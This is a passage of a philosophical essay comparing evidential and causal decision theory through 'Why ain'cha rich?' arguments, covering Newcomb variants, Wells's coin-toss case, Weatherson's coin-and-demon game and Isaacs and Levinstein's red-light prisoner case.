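The bettors can be said to have "the same opportunities" over the whole betting series, because each faces the same games and could make at most $110 over 100 of them. The opportunities differ with the transparent boxes, where someone who finds A full can take $11 and someone who finds it empty can take only $1.

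The table shows that Arntzenius's examples are a problem for evidentialists who defend taking the opaque box alone simply because one-boxers are richer on average. These evidentialists must also accept that people should leave the visible dollar behind and ignore Mary's announcements, and EDT recommends neither. But an evidentialist who compares only people with the same information gets EDT's answer in every row. The causal theorist can be just as consistent by comparing opportunities, so we can't tell from these three cases which standard is right.

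### Fairness and making a difference

Bales looks for a condition on fair comparisons that both sides could accept. He proposes that people's winnings reflect how rationally they chose only if their circumstances are the same except for their choices and whatever those choices *make a difference to*. This rules out comparing the blue-eyed and green-eyed people in the variant that Wells describes, because their choices make no difference to their eye colour.

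The two sides disagree about what a choice makes a difference to. Causal theorists count only what the choice influences, while evidentialists can also count what it is evidence for. The million in the opaque box is therefore an unfair advantage on the causal reading, but part of what one-boxing achieves on the evidential reading. Bales concludes that the argument from riches can't settle the dispute, because we have to take a side before we can decide whether the comparison is fair.

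Applying his condition to the betting series creates a problem for the causal theorist. Neither the winning team nor the announcement depends causally on the bet. If both must be the same for everyone we compare, those people will all have made the same bet, so we can't compare the two bets. For example, everyone who heard "you will lose" before a Yankees win backed the Red Sox. The causal theorist can reply that the announcement isn't a relevant circumstance because it doesn't affect what either bet would pay. That is reasonable by his standards, but an evidentialist won't agree that the bettor's best information is irrelevant.

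On the evidential reading, the condition gives different results at different times. Before the announcement, Mary's bet is evidence about which announcement she will hear. The announcement therefore counts as something her choice makes a difference to, and it is fair to compare all the bets. Once she has heard the announcement, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she must compare only bets that followed the same words. The condition therefore supports betting on the Yankees before the announcement and on the Red Sox after it. Bales describes a deadlock between two theories, but here an evidentialist also has to decide which of her own comparisons to trust.

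### Wealth created and wealth held

Gallow suggests judging people by how much wealth their choices create rather than by how much they have at the end. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe argues with a one-boxer called Erica about why Erica is richer. Chloe proposes this measure after several attempts to give them equal opportunities fail.

Suppose there are two options, A and B. The wealth that A creates is the difference between what it pays and what B would have paid in the same causal situation, averaged over the situations that the agent would expect if she chose A:

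$$G(A) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid A)\,[u(A \,\&\, K) - u(B \,\&\, K)]$$

A rational agent chooses the option with the higher G. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking one would have, so taking both creates $1,000 and taking one destroys $1,000, however rich one-boxers are. Chloe compares Erica to someone who inherits a fortune. We would judge his investments by what he did with the money, since the size of his fortune mostly reflects what he inherited.

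Erica asks why they shouldn't just compare how much their fortunes grew. Chloe replies with a version where the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into their bank accounts the day before, and they then choose whether to take the other $1,000. A one-boxer's fortune wouldn't grow when she chose, while a two-boxer's would grow by $1,000. Chloe thinks the date of the deposit shouldn't change who chose well.

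Her measure also handles choices where every option looks bad once the agent expects to take it. In one of Gallow's games, an 80% reliable predictor has put $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to open. Whichever door the player opens, she will average $20, when the other would have averaged $80. Each choice destroys $60, so either is acceptable.

In another game, envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expects the player to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is 90% reliable. Someone who takes X gets $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have given her. Someone who takes Y gets $20, which is $70 less than X would have given her on average. Chloe would take X because the loss is smaller, and she would expect to end up with half as much as Erica, who would take Y. Chloe accepts this because she thinks circumstances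 can make rational people poor.

This seems a promising way for a causal theorist to defend two-boxing. But what happens if we apply it to Mary's bets? The two bets are opposite sides of one wager, so whatever one pays, the other would have lost. If u(A & K) is the payoff of one bet, the payoff of the other is −u(A & K), and the difference between them is 2u(A & K). The formula therefore becomes

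$$G(A) = 2\sum_{K} P(K \mid A)\,u(A \,\&\, K) = 2V(A)$$

For these bets, the wealth created is exactly twice the evidential value:

| | Yankees bet creates | Red Sox bet creates |
|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | $1.40 | −$1.40 |
| After "you will win" | $2 | $4 |
| After "you will lose" | −$4 | −$2 |

Over a series of 100 games, someone who always backs the Yankees makes $140, while Mary loses $140. But someone who follows Chloe's rule after each announcement will back the Red Sox every time. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to hold, because doubling both values never changes which is higher, and the rule switches teams at the same 94.6% reliability as EDT.

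So Chloe's measure supports taking both boxes, but she can't use the betting series against Erica, because she would also back the Red Sox and lose the same $70.

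## Does an evidential agent still do worse when everyone gets the same chances?

The betting series is a weak argument for CDT, partly because a causal bettor who knows himself can't be sure he will bet on the Yankees. Wells wanted a better argument, based on a case where everyone has the same opportunities, so that nobody can blame the evidential agent's losses on a biased predictor. He also wanted CDT to recommend the same choice whatever the agent expects to do.

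### When winnings are a sign of good choices

The people in Wells's blue-eyes case get rich because of their eye colour, and in spite of how they choose.

Wells allows that winnings can sometimes show how well people choose. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. You have to take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Watson always takes it for free and makes $1,000 a round on average. Dudley always pays and loses $2,000 a round on average. Dudley gets a check as often as Watson does, so the only reason he does worse is that he pays for a box he could take for free.

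How much someone wins depends on what they choose and on their circumstances, by which Wells means the causal situation in which they choose. We don't credit people with good judgment for circumstances outside their control, so Wells accepts an argument from riches only if the circumstances don't differ systematically between the people we compare. This condition holds for Watson and Dudley but not for one-boxers and two-boxers.

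In Viewcomb, people can look into the opaque box for free or pay not to look. An evidentialist who pays finds the million about as often as someone who looks and still takes only the opaque box. If a fair comparison of winnings required only that these two people have equal opportunities, the second would count as the better chooser because she saves the fee, even though leaving $1,000 in plain sight is irrational on both theories. Wells avoids this result in a footnote. He is inclined to think that we can draw no conclusion from people's winnings if the set-up puts *any* of the available choices at a disadvantage, as Viewcomb does with taking both boxes. He doesn't argue for this condition, but the case he later describes meets it.

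Critics can also question what counts as an opportunity. Ahmed compares Newcomb's problem with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into debates about free will. A man acts by his own choice, but a bystander who can foresee his decisions would have stepped in if he had been about to decide otherwise. Philosophers usually say that this man couldn't have done anything else. But Wells's claim that a two-boxer had no chance of a million depends on holding fixed what the predictor has already done. If we likewise hold fixed that the bystander didn't step in, the man did have an opportunity to act differently. According to Ahmed, anyone who defends two-boxing by citing missing opportunities must accept that people in Frankfurt's examples have the opportunity to act differently.

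This dispute matters less for Wells's new case, because there a fair coin fills everyone's box.

### A coin toss with a light

Wells calls the case Newcomb Coin Toss. It starts with the same box, the same check or invoice, and the same choice between taking the box for free and buying it for $3,000. Once the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it, and then switches a light on or off by this rule:

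| | Forecast: she takes it for free | Forecast: she buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | light on | second coin toss decides |
| Invoice in the box | second coin toss decides | light off |

The agent can look at the light for free before she chooses. If she would rather choose without looking, she has to pay $2,000.

Neither the forecast nor the light affects what is in the box. Like the announcements in the betting series, though, the light carries information about two things combined. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and compare 100 rounds in which people buy the box with 100 in which they take it for free. If everything happens at its expected rate, there are 50 checks and 50 invoices in each group:

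| | Buyers | People who take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 25 rounds, average +$3,000 | 75 rounds, average +$2,667 |
| Light off | 75 rounds, average −$3,667 | 25 rounds, average −$4,000 |
| All rounds | 100 rounds, average −$2,000 | 100 rounds, average +$1,000 |

This is Simpson's paradox again. Buyers do $333 better whether the light is on or off, but $3,000 worse overall, because they see the light on in only a quarter of their rounds. When a buyer sees it on, the box always contains a check, since the predictor leaves the light off if it foresees a purchase and the box contains an invoice.

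Wells does his sums for a predictor that is 99% reliable. Take a buyer who sees that the light is on. The probability that there is a check and the light comes on, given that she buys, is 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.2525. For an invoice and a light that comes on, it is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The probability of a check is therefore 0.2525/0.255, or about 0.99, and her expected value is about 0.99 × $3,000 − 0.01 × $7,000 = $2,900. For someone who sees the same light and takes the box for free, the probability of a check is only about 0.67. When the light is off, it is about 0.33 for a buyer and 0.01 for someone who doesn't pay. The evidential values are then roughly as follows:

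| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the light on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| After seeing the light off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |
| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

So EDT recommends taking the box for free if the agent hasn't looked, and paying $3,000 for it if she has, whatever she saw.

The recommendation to buy depends on a very good predictor. A box with a check is worth $10,000 more than a box with an invoice, so a purchase at $3,000 has to raise the probability of a check by more than 0.3. If the predictor has reliability r, it raises this probability by

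$$\frac{2r-1}{3+4r-4r^2}$$

whether the light is on or off. This exceeds 0.3 only when r is above about 0.968. Even with a perfect predictor it is one third, so an evidentialist who has seen the light would never pay more than about $3,333 for the free box.

In the betting series, Mary chose between two bets, each of which would have been the better one in some of the games. Here the two options are the same box with and without a bill for $3,000. If x is the agent's credence that it contains a check, the causal values in dollars are

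U(take it for free) = 10,000x − 4,000

U(buy it) = 10,000x − 7,000

Taking the box for free is better by $3,000 for every x. A causal agent therefore doesn't need to consider what he expects to do, and his choice has none of the instability that Wells found in the betting series. Gallow's Chloe, whose rule led her to back the Red Sox, would take the box for free too, because this always creates $3,000 of wealth by her measure.

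Evidentialists are used to this sort of objection, since one-boxers also give up money they could take no matter what the opaque box contains. But one-boxers as a group end up with more money than two-boxers, whereas people who buy Wells's box end up with less than people who take it for free.

### Eva pays and Casey doesn't

Wells brings back Eva, who follows EDT, and Casey, who follows CDT. Both are now reflective. They face the coin toss once a month and, as before, forget earlier rounds.

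Eva knows she will buy the box if she looks at the light, whatever she sees. Her average result would be 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000. If she pays $2,000 not to look, she will take the box for free and average 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000, so she pays. Casey knows he will take the box for free whatever the light shows, so he doesn't pay, and he averages 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000.

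After 100 months, Eva is about $100,000 poorer and Casey is about $100,000 richer. Eva would have paid up to $3,000 a month to avoid looking, because looking leads her to waste that much on the box.

The comparison seems fair. Eva and Casey both take the box for free, so a reliable predictor makes the same forecast about them, and the light comes on equally often for both, although Eva doesn't see it. They also get the same number of checks on average. If we gave them the same box each month, Eva would finish every month $2,000 behind Casey, entirely because of the fee.

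The evidentialist also can't easily object that "same opportunities" is a causal theorist's notion. Before anyone looks at the light, the probability that the box contains a check is one half whether or not the agent decides to buy it, so the decision isn't even *evidence* about what is in the box. The deadlock Bales described, over whether a choice makes a difference to what it merely indicates, therefore doesn't arise.

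Wells concludes that the best explanation of Eva's poverty is that EDT gives her bad advice. He points out that this doesn't contradict Lewis's proof about richly rewarded options, because in Newcomb Coin Toss nobody has rewarded any option in advance. Eva loses money because she knows what she would do if she looked.

She wouldn't need to pay if she could fix both choices at the start, and some philosophers defend EDT on that ground. But Casey can't fix his choices in advance either, and he still does better.

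### Do they face the same first choice?

Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which followers of EDT have the same opportunities as followers of CDT but end up poorer. He derives four possible decision problems from Wells's example and holds that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though they typically have better opportunities for making money. He also claims that in another case, followers of CDT have the same opportunities but end up worse off.

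The choice after seeing the light shows how an evidentialist could do at least as well. If we treat it as a separate decision problem and compare only people who have seen the light on, buyers average about $200 more than people who take the box for free, given a 99% reliable predictor. But the buyers also have better opportunities, because their boxes contain a check 99% of the time instead of 67%. A causal theorist would say that the buyers were lucky with their boxes and then wasted $3,000. If we compare people from the start, when their boxes are equally good, the buyers no longer have an advantage.

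Ahmed also has an objection to comparing Eva and Casey at the start. As Weatherson reports it, the objection is that they are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay. Eva knows that she will follow EDT later and Casey knows that he will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about something that matters to the decision. Their first choice looks like this:

| | Pay $2,000 not to look | Look at the light |
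|---|---|---|
| Eva, who will buy the box if she looks | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Casey, who will take it for free if he looks | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |

Each of them picks the better option in their own row. EDT and CDT agree about this choice. As Weatherson notes, a causal theorist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would also pay the fee. After paying, Eva takes the box for free, which CDT also recommends. So she ends up poorer than Casey, even though a causal theorist in her position would have made the same choices.

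This is a good objection to inferring Eva's mistakes from how much money she has. But the two rows differ because of the advice that EDT would give her at the second stage. That advice is why she pays, and the causal theorist can criticize it. Similarly, someone who knows that he can't stop gambling once he enters a casino is sensible to pay a friend to keep him out, but we wouldn't say that he handles money as well as an ordinary visitor does.

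Weatherson has a different answer. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist who knows himself thinks his opaque box is empty, while an evidentialist thinks hers is full of money. If people's winnings aren't comparable when they have different credences about their situation, we can't compare one-boxers with two-boxers, and the evidentialist can't use the argument from riches in the case where she most wants to.

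She might try to separate the two differences. In Newcomb's problem, the agents' beliefs about the box depend on what they expect to choose *now*, so they could start with the same beliefs if neither had decided yet. Eva and Casey differ at the first stage in what they expect to choose *later*, but we can remove that difference by making them less reflective. Suppose neither knows which theory they follow, and each thinks they are equally likely to buy the box or take it for free once they have seen the light. Each then expects looking to be worth 0.5 × (−$2,000) + 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500. That is better than the −$1,000 they expect if they pay, so both look. Casey takes the box for free and averages $1,000, while Eva buys it and averages −$2,000.

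When both have the same evidence at the first stage, Eva is $3,000 a month behind Casey instead of $2,000. Her knowledge of herself had reduced her losses from following EDT. An evidentialist can still say that Eva did better than Casey would have predicted for her given the light she saw, but this again compares only people with the same information, which is bound to favour EDT.

### Weatherson's coin and demon

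Weatherson wanted a case where Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply. He adapted it from signalling games, which economists and philosophers use to study how one player's behaviour reveals something that another player wants to know. Here a human player, Chooser, sees how a fair coin has landed, and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the announcement but hasn't seen the coin, and it tries to guess how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

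| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

The demon gets 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Before the game, it predicts Chooser's whole strategy, meaning what she will say on heads and on tails, and it is almost always right. It then bases its guess on that prediction and what it hears. If it expects "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, it can infer from the announcement how the coin landed. If it expects "Up" either way, it learns nothing from hearing "Up", so it guesses by tossing its own coin. It also tosses a coin if it hears something it didn't predict for either outcome.

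On heads, Chooser should obviously say "Up", because that pays at least 40 and "Down" pays nothing. Every theory agrees about this, and the demon knows it. On tails, the expected payoffs depend on what the demon predicted she would say:

| After tails | Demon predicted "Up" on tails | Demon predicted "Down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| She says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

In the left-hand column, the demon guesses at random. If she says "Up", it has learned nothing, and she gets the average of 40 and 28. If she says "Down", it is surprised, and she gets the average of 0 and 44. In the right-hand column, the demon takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. She gets 40 if she says "Up", which misleads it, and 44 if she says "Down", which lets it guess correctly.

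If the demon is reliable enough, EDT recommends "Down", because a correctly predicted "Down" yields 44 and a correctly predicted "Up" yields 34. Gallow's version of CDT is instead based on how much better each announcement is than the other, given what the demon predicted. "Up" is better by 12 if the demon predicted "Up", and "Down" is better by 4 if it predicted "Down", so this theory recommends "Up".

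An evidentialist thus says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, and the demon guesses correctly in both cases. She gets 40 or 44, for an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up", so the demon has to guess at random, and all four payoffs for saying "Up" are equally likely, for an average of 127.

Poker players will recognise what has happened. A player who bets only when she has a good hand reveals her hand by betting, so she wins little with it. If she also bets with bad hands, her opponents can't tell, and her good hands make more money. Chooser's "Up" on tails works like a bluff, and what it earns her comes when the coin lands heads:

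| | Average on heads | Average on tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT: "Up" on heads, "Down" on tails | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Gallow's theory: always "Up" | 220 | 34 | 127 |

The two theories recommend different choices only on tails, and the evidentialist does better by 10 there. She does worse on heads, where both theories recommend saying "Up".

Chooser also differs from Mary, who preferred the Red Sox after either announcement. Before the coin lands, an evidential Chooser prefers to plan on saying "Up" whatever happens, which is worth 127 to her. She still prefers "Up" after heads, but switches to "Down" after tails, because she can no longer get the 400 and saying "Down" is better evidence of a good result.

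Ahmed objected that Eva and Casey expected different things of themselves at another stage. In Weatherson's game, everyone who sees tails agrees that she would have said "Up" on heads, and that the demon would have predicted this. If an evidentialist and a follower of Gallow's theory know how they will choose, they may disagree about what the demon predicted for tails. But one-boxers and two-boxers have the same kind of disagreement about what is in the opaque box.

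### A payoff that neither theory looks at

Weatherson changes a single number to show that evidentialists shouldn't argue from riches at all. He doesn't offer his game as an argument against EDT.

Replace the 400 with x, the payoff when the coin lands heads, Chooser says "Up" and the demon guesses tails. As long as x is above zero, Chooser still does better to say "Up" on heads. The four numbers she considers after tails don't include x, so nothing changes there either. Both theories give exactly the same advice as before. The evidentialist still averages 42, because the demon never guesses wrongly when she says "Up" on heads. Someone who always says "Up" averages

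$$\frac{40 + x + 40 + 28}{4} = \frac{108 + x}{4}$$

This is above 42 only if x is above 60:

| Payoff x | EDT's average | Gallow's theory's average | Who is richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42 | 127 | follower of Gallow's theory |
| 100 | 42 | 52 | follower of Gallow's theory |
| 60 | 42 | 42 | neither |
| 20 | 42 | 32 | evidentialist |

If riches showed which theory gives better advice, whether Chooser should say "Up" or "Down" on tails would depend on x, a payoff she can get only on heads. She has already seen the coin, so she knows she can't get x. Neither theory's advice on tails depends on x, and Weatherson calls it something of a coincidence when the comparison favours a theory like Gallow's.

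Weatherson traces this to the fact that EDT and Gallow's theory are both consequentialist in the economist Peter Hammond's sense, meaning that what they recommend at any point depends only on what can still happen. Asking which theory's followers end up richer on average amounts to asking which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game began, and the answer depends on outcomes that an agent may since have ruled out. He thinks it is incoherent to settle a dispute between two consequentialist theories by a standard that neither uses. He admits that he hasn't proved this for every such theory.

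A theory that evaluated whole strategies wouldn't have this problem. It would recommend saying "Up" on tails when x is above 60 and "Down" when x is below 60, so its recommendation would change at the same point as the ranking. Functional decision theory is the best-known theory that departs from consequentialism in Hammond's sense. Weatherson leaves open whether its defenders can use the argument from riches, and thinks there are other reasons to reject the theory.

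### Which causal theory?

It would be a mistake to say that CDT beats EDT in Weatherson's game when x is 400, because causal theorists don't agree about what Chooser should do on tails. They all agree that she should choose an option that is better whatever the demon predicted. Here there isn't one. "Up" is better if the demon predicted "Up", and "Down" is better if it predicted "Down". Weatherson sorts the causal theories into four groups by what they recommend when this happens:

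| Causal theorists | What they recommend | On tails |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius, Gustafsson | compare the two cells where the prediction is right, as EDT does | "Down" |
| Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett | choose the option with the higher total across both columns | "Up", since 74 is more than 66 |
| Spencer, Fusco | either option is permissible | either |
| Joyce | it depends on how likely she thought each option when she began to deliberate | either, depending on where she starts |

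Comparing totals, as in the second row, is equivalent to comparing the gains of 12 and 4. For Joyce's view, we can work out roughly where the dividing line falls. If p is Chooser's credence that the demon predicted "Up" on tails, the causal values are

U("Up") = 34p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 6p

U("Down") = 22p + 44(1 − p) = 44 − 22p

"Up" is better if p is above one quarter. Since the demon is reliable, p is close to her credence that she will say "Up". If that credence starts above one quarter, deliberation will raise it, and she will end up saying "Up". If it starts lower, she will end up saying "Down".

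Arntzenius designed the betting series to show that evidentialists lose money, but by Weatherson's account, Arntzenius's own theory gives the same advice as EDT here and earns the same 42. Any comparison of evidentialists with causal theorists has to specify a causal theory, since there are several, while EDT is a single theory. Beating EDT in this game is no reason to accept Gallow's theory, because its followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and end up poorer than evidentialists. Weatherson thinks a better average in one problem means little if the other theory does better in another.

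### Does this undermine Wells's argument too?

Weatherson treats Wells as an ally who assumes, for the sake of argument, that arguments from riches work in order to show that they don't. But Wells presents his argument differently. He thinks that such arguments fail when opportunities are unequal and succeed when they are equal, and he gives up EDT because of an argument of this kind that he constructs himself.

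By Wells's standard, Weatherson's game isn't a fair comparison. Suppose the coin lands heads and the player says "Up". If she is an evidentialist, the demon is certain to guess heads, because it has predicted that she would say "Down" on tails. If she follows Gallow's theory, the demon guesses at random. So only the follower of Gallow's theory has any chance of 400, even though both players say the same word after the same toss, and neither can now change what the demon predicted. Wells could therefore agree with Weatherson that the averages of 42 and 127 prove nothing, without giving up his own argument.

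Changing a payoff doesn't help Eva in Newcomb Coin Toss either. Suppose the check is for $20,000 instead of $6,000. An evidentialist who looks will still buy the box, because a larger check makes her more eager for evidence that the box contains one. Eva will therefore still pay $2,000 not to look. She and Casey both become much richer, but she stays $2,000 a month behind him. Changing the invoice also leaves the gap the same, provided that Eva would still buy the box after looking. As long as she pays the fee and they both then take the box for free, changing its contents can't put her ahead.

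## Can the same thing happen with no outside predictor?

Mary and Eva lose money because something can foresee their choices almost perfectly. Isaacs and Levinstein find it odd that Arntzenius's predictor forecasts whether bets will win, and they wanted a case against EDT without an outside predictor. The only prediction in their case is the agent's own expectation that he will act the same way whenever he is in the same situation, which is a kind of prediction people make all the time.

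### A prisoner and a red light

A gang has abducted a man called John and tossed a fair coin in private. They will free him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell with a signal light. Green stands for heads and red for tails, and in each round the light matches the coin with 90% probability.

If John sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red, however the coin landed. His captors then erase his memory of the round, so he never knows which round he is in. If he pays in the second round, there is no later light and he just loses the dollar. He is certain that he decides the same way whenever he sees red.

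John has just seen a red light. Paying can't change how the coin landed, so CDT tells him to keep his dollar, as does functional decision theory. EDT asks how likely torture is given that he pays, compared with how likely it is given that he doesn't. To find out, take 1,000 runs with a John who never pays and 1,000 with a John who always pays on red, and suppose that everything happens at its expected rate:

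| | Never pays | Always pays on red |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, red twice | 405 runs | 450 runs |
| Tails, red once | 90 | 45 |
| Tails, no red | 5 | 5 |
| Heads, red twice | 5 | 50 |
| Heads, red once | 90 | 45 |
| Heads, no red | 405 | 405 |

The non-payer sees a red light 1,000 times, and 900 of those sightings are in tails runs. The payer sees one 1,090 times, 945 of them in tails runs. If we count each sighting, the probability of torture given a red light is therefore

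non-payer: 900/1,000 = 0.90

payer: 945/1,090 ≈ 0.867

Paying makes torture look less likely. If John has seen red and always pays, he expects to spend about $1.92 in total, because he will probably see red twice. With this policy, the probability of torture falls by about 0.033. So EDT recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $58 to him.

But the captors torture both Johns in exactly 500 of the 1,000 runs. The payer also hands over $1,090, an average of $1.09 a run, and gets nothing for it.

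### Where the good news comes from

Sorting the red lights by round shows what John is paying for:

| | Never pays | Always pays on red |
|---|---|---|
| Red in round 1 | 450 of 500 in tails runs (90%) | 450 of 500 in tails runs (90%) |
| Red in round 2 | 450 of 500 in tails runs (90%) | 495 of 590 in tails runs (83.9%) |

If this is round 1, the red light is as bad a sign for the payer as for the non-payer. If it is round 2, paying now is too late to have any effect. The probability is lower for the payer only because this may be round 2 and he may already have paid in round 1, in which case the light he sees means nothing. John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid in round 1.

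Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before they get a migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Nobody should want this, because they would have just as many migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend signing up either, since the risk of a migraine is the same whether or not one does. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had signed up.

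Like Mary, John changes his mind in a way he could have foreseen. Before the first light, he prefers never paying to always paying, which is worth $1.09 less under EDT. After a red light, he prefers to pay. But unlike Mary's payment for silence, John's payment doesn't improve any later choice.

### Does a second red light count twice?

The figures of 0.90 and 0.867 come from counting red lights, so a run with two red lights counts twice. Whether John should count this way depends on how one treats *self-locating beliefs*, such as "This is round 2". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines these as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself.

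The standard puzzle about such beliefs is *Sleeping Beauty*, in which experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She never remembers an earlier waking. "Halfers" say that her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once, while "thirders" say it should be 1/3, because only a third of all wakings follow heads.

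A thirder counts John's red lights one by one and gets 0.90 and 0.867. One kind of halfer says that learning something about one's own position should never by itself change one's credences about how the world is. Michael Titelbaum calls this the *Relevance-Limiting Thesis*. On this view, John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. That happens in 590 runs out of 1,000 whether he pays or not, because paying only affects lights that come after a red one. The coin landed tails in 495 of those runs, so the probability of torture is 495/590, or about 0.839, in both cases. Paying is therefore no evidence against torture, and EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

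Other halfers would agree with the thirders here. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, notes that halfers disagree about how to extend their position to other examples. Some treat the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the experiment. John sees two lights in every run, so a random draw from his lights also gives 0.90 and 0.867.

Isaacs and Levinstein reject the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, and say most philosophers do too. Suppose the device replaced each green flash with the series green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. A green light would still seem to be some evidence of heads. But John would be certain to see at least one light of each colour, so according to the thesis he would learn nothing about the coin from any of them.

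### Bright and dim lights

They also adapt the case so that the thesis no longer matters, using a trick of Titelbaum's. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John never sees the same kind of light twice, so "I see a dim red light" and "I see a dim red light at least once" are true in exactly the same runs. If he never pays, he sees a dim red light in 90% of tails runs and 10% of heads runs, so the probability of torture is 0.90. If he pays on any red light, those figures rise to 94.5% and 14.5%, and the probability falls to 0.945/1.09, again about 0.867. This calculation holds on all the major views about self-locating belief, so a halfer who follows EDT should also pay.

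John could now also treat bright and dim red lights differently. Isaacs and Levinstein remark, without showing the calculations, that he will prefer paying on any red light to these more complicated options. Their method doesn't seem to support this. When John sees a dim red light, the earlier light, if there was one, was bright. So only a payment on a bright red light can make the dim light less reliable. The best news he could get is that he pays when the light is bright and keeps his dollar when it is dim. The probability of torture would still be 0.867, and he would expect to spend about 83 cents instead of $1.92.

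This doesn't rescue EDT in the case as they describe it, because John is certain that he decides the same way on any red light. But the problem depends heavily on that certainty. For it to arise, his choice under a dim light has to be evidence of what he does under a bright one, even though he can tell the two situations apart.

### Which comparison could favour the payer?

Isaacs and Levinstein think that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which supports EDT in Newcomb's problem, counts against it here. Adapting an argument that Ahmed and Price used against causal theorists, they argue that EDT recommends paying even though everyone can foresee that non-payers do better on average.

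In Mary's case, evidentialists could reply by comparing only people with the same information. John can try the same reply, since torture follows 86.7% of the payer's red lights and 90% of the non-payer's. But this comparison counts a man twice if he sees red twice, even though he is tortured only once. If we count each man once if he ever sees red, 495 out of 590 are tortured, among payers and non-payers alike. The payer's rate per red light is lower because he has paid for extra red lights.

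What John cares about happens to him once per run, so it seems weak for an evidentialist to defend counting red lights by saying that each one is an occasion for choice. Mary's sorted table avoided this problem by counting every dollar once.

### Is EDT an ostrich?

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that it tells people to avoid bad news instead of bad outcomes. Isaacs and Levinstein agree but think that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example. Functional decision theory also takes one box there, because it treats the prediction as depending on how the agent decides. So an agent can have a reason to take one box other than avoiding bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein find no such reason for John's payment, which only makes a red light less worrying.

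Ahmed had already answered the ostrich charge in *Evidential Decision Theory*. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he says that "ostrich-like" has several senses, some of which apply to every standard decision theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. He prefers a sense in which an ostrich-like theory would tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because an agent works out its value with her current credences, and by those credences the world is no better if she takes it.

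Isaacs and Levinstein accept all this and don't want to argue over the definition. They object to the payment itself. John tampers with the signal on which he bases his beliefs, though not with the beliefs themselves. He is happy to do so because he uses his own payment as evidence that someone has already tampered with the signal.

### Feeling the pull, and sticking to the choice

Evidentialists have two older ways to avoid unwelcome advice. One is the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s to show that EDT doesn't recommend taking one box. He argued that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the prediction and her choice. She can feel their pull before she acts, and once she has, acting on it gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Isaacs and Levinstein think that this can't help John, because the red light's reliability depends on whether he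 paid last time, and no feeling can substitute for that fact. Since he is certain that he decides alike each time, he can infer from his choice whether he paid last time, whatever pull he feels.

The other way is to require that a choice be *ratifiable*, meaning that carrying it out still looks best to the agent when she supposes she has decided on it. Bell and colleagues' learners had to meet this condition before they could settle. Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem within his own evidential theory.

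Suppose John has made up his mind to pay on red. His credence in torture is then 0.867. If at the last moment he kept the dollar, he would still have decided to pay in the other round too, so his credence would stay where it was and he would be a dollar better off. Paying is therefore not ratifiable. Now suppose that he has decided not to pay. His credence is 0.90, a payment by mistake would leave it there, and he would be a dollar worse off. Not paying is ratifiable, and an evidentialist who accepts the requirement keeps his money. (This assumes that a slip now is no evidence of a slip in the other round. If John is certain that he repeats even his slips, the argument fails.)

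Isaacs and Levinstein grant that the requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes rules out every option. Schwarz similarly complains that rules of this kind often give no verdict in the cases they are meant to resolve. In the betting series, for example, neither of Mary's bets is ratifiable after "you will lose", for the reasons that made Casey's choice unstable. Both are ratifiable after "you will win", and if she then picks the one with the higher evidential value, she backs the Red Sox, as before.

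An evidentialist who accepts the requirement must also give up her best-known recommendation, taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because only taking both boxes is ratifiable. She can then no longer defend her theory by pointing out that people who take one box end up richer.

### A sure loss with an honest bookmaker

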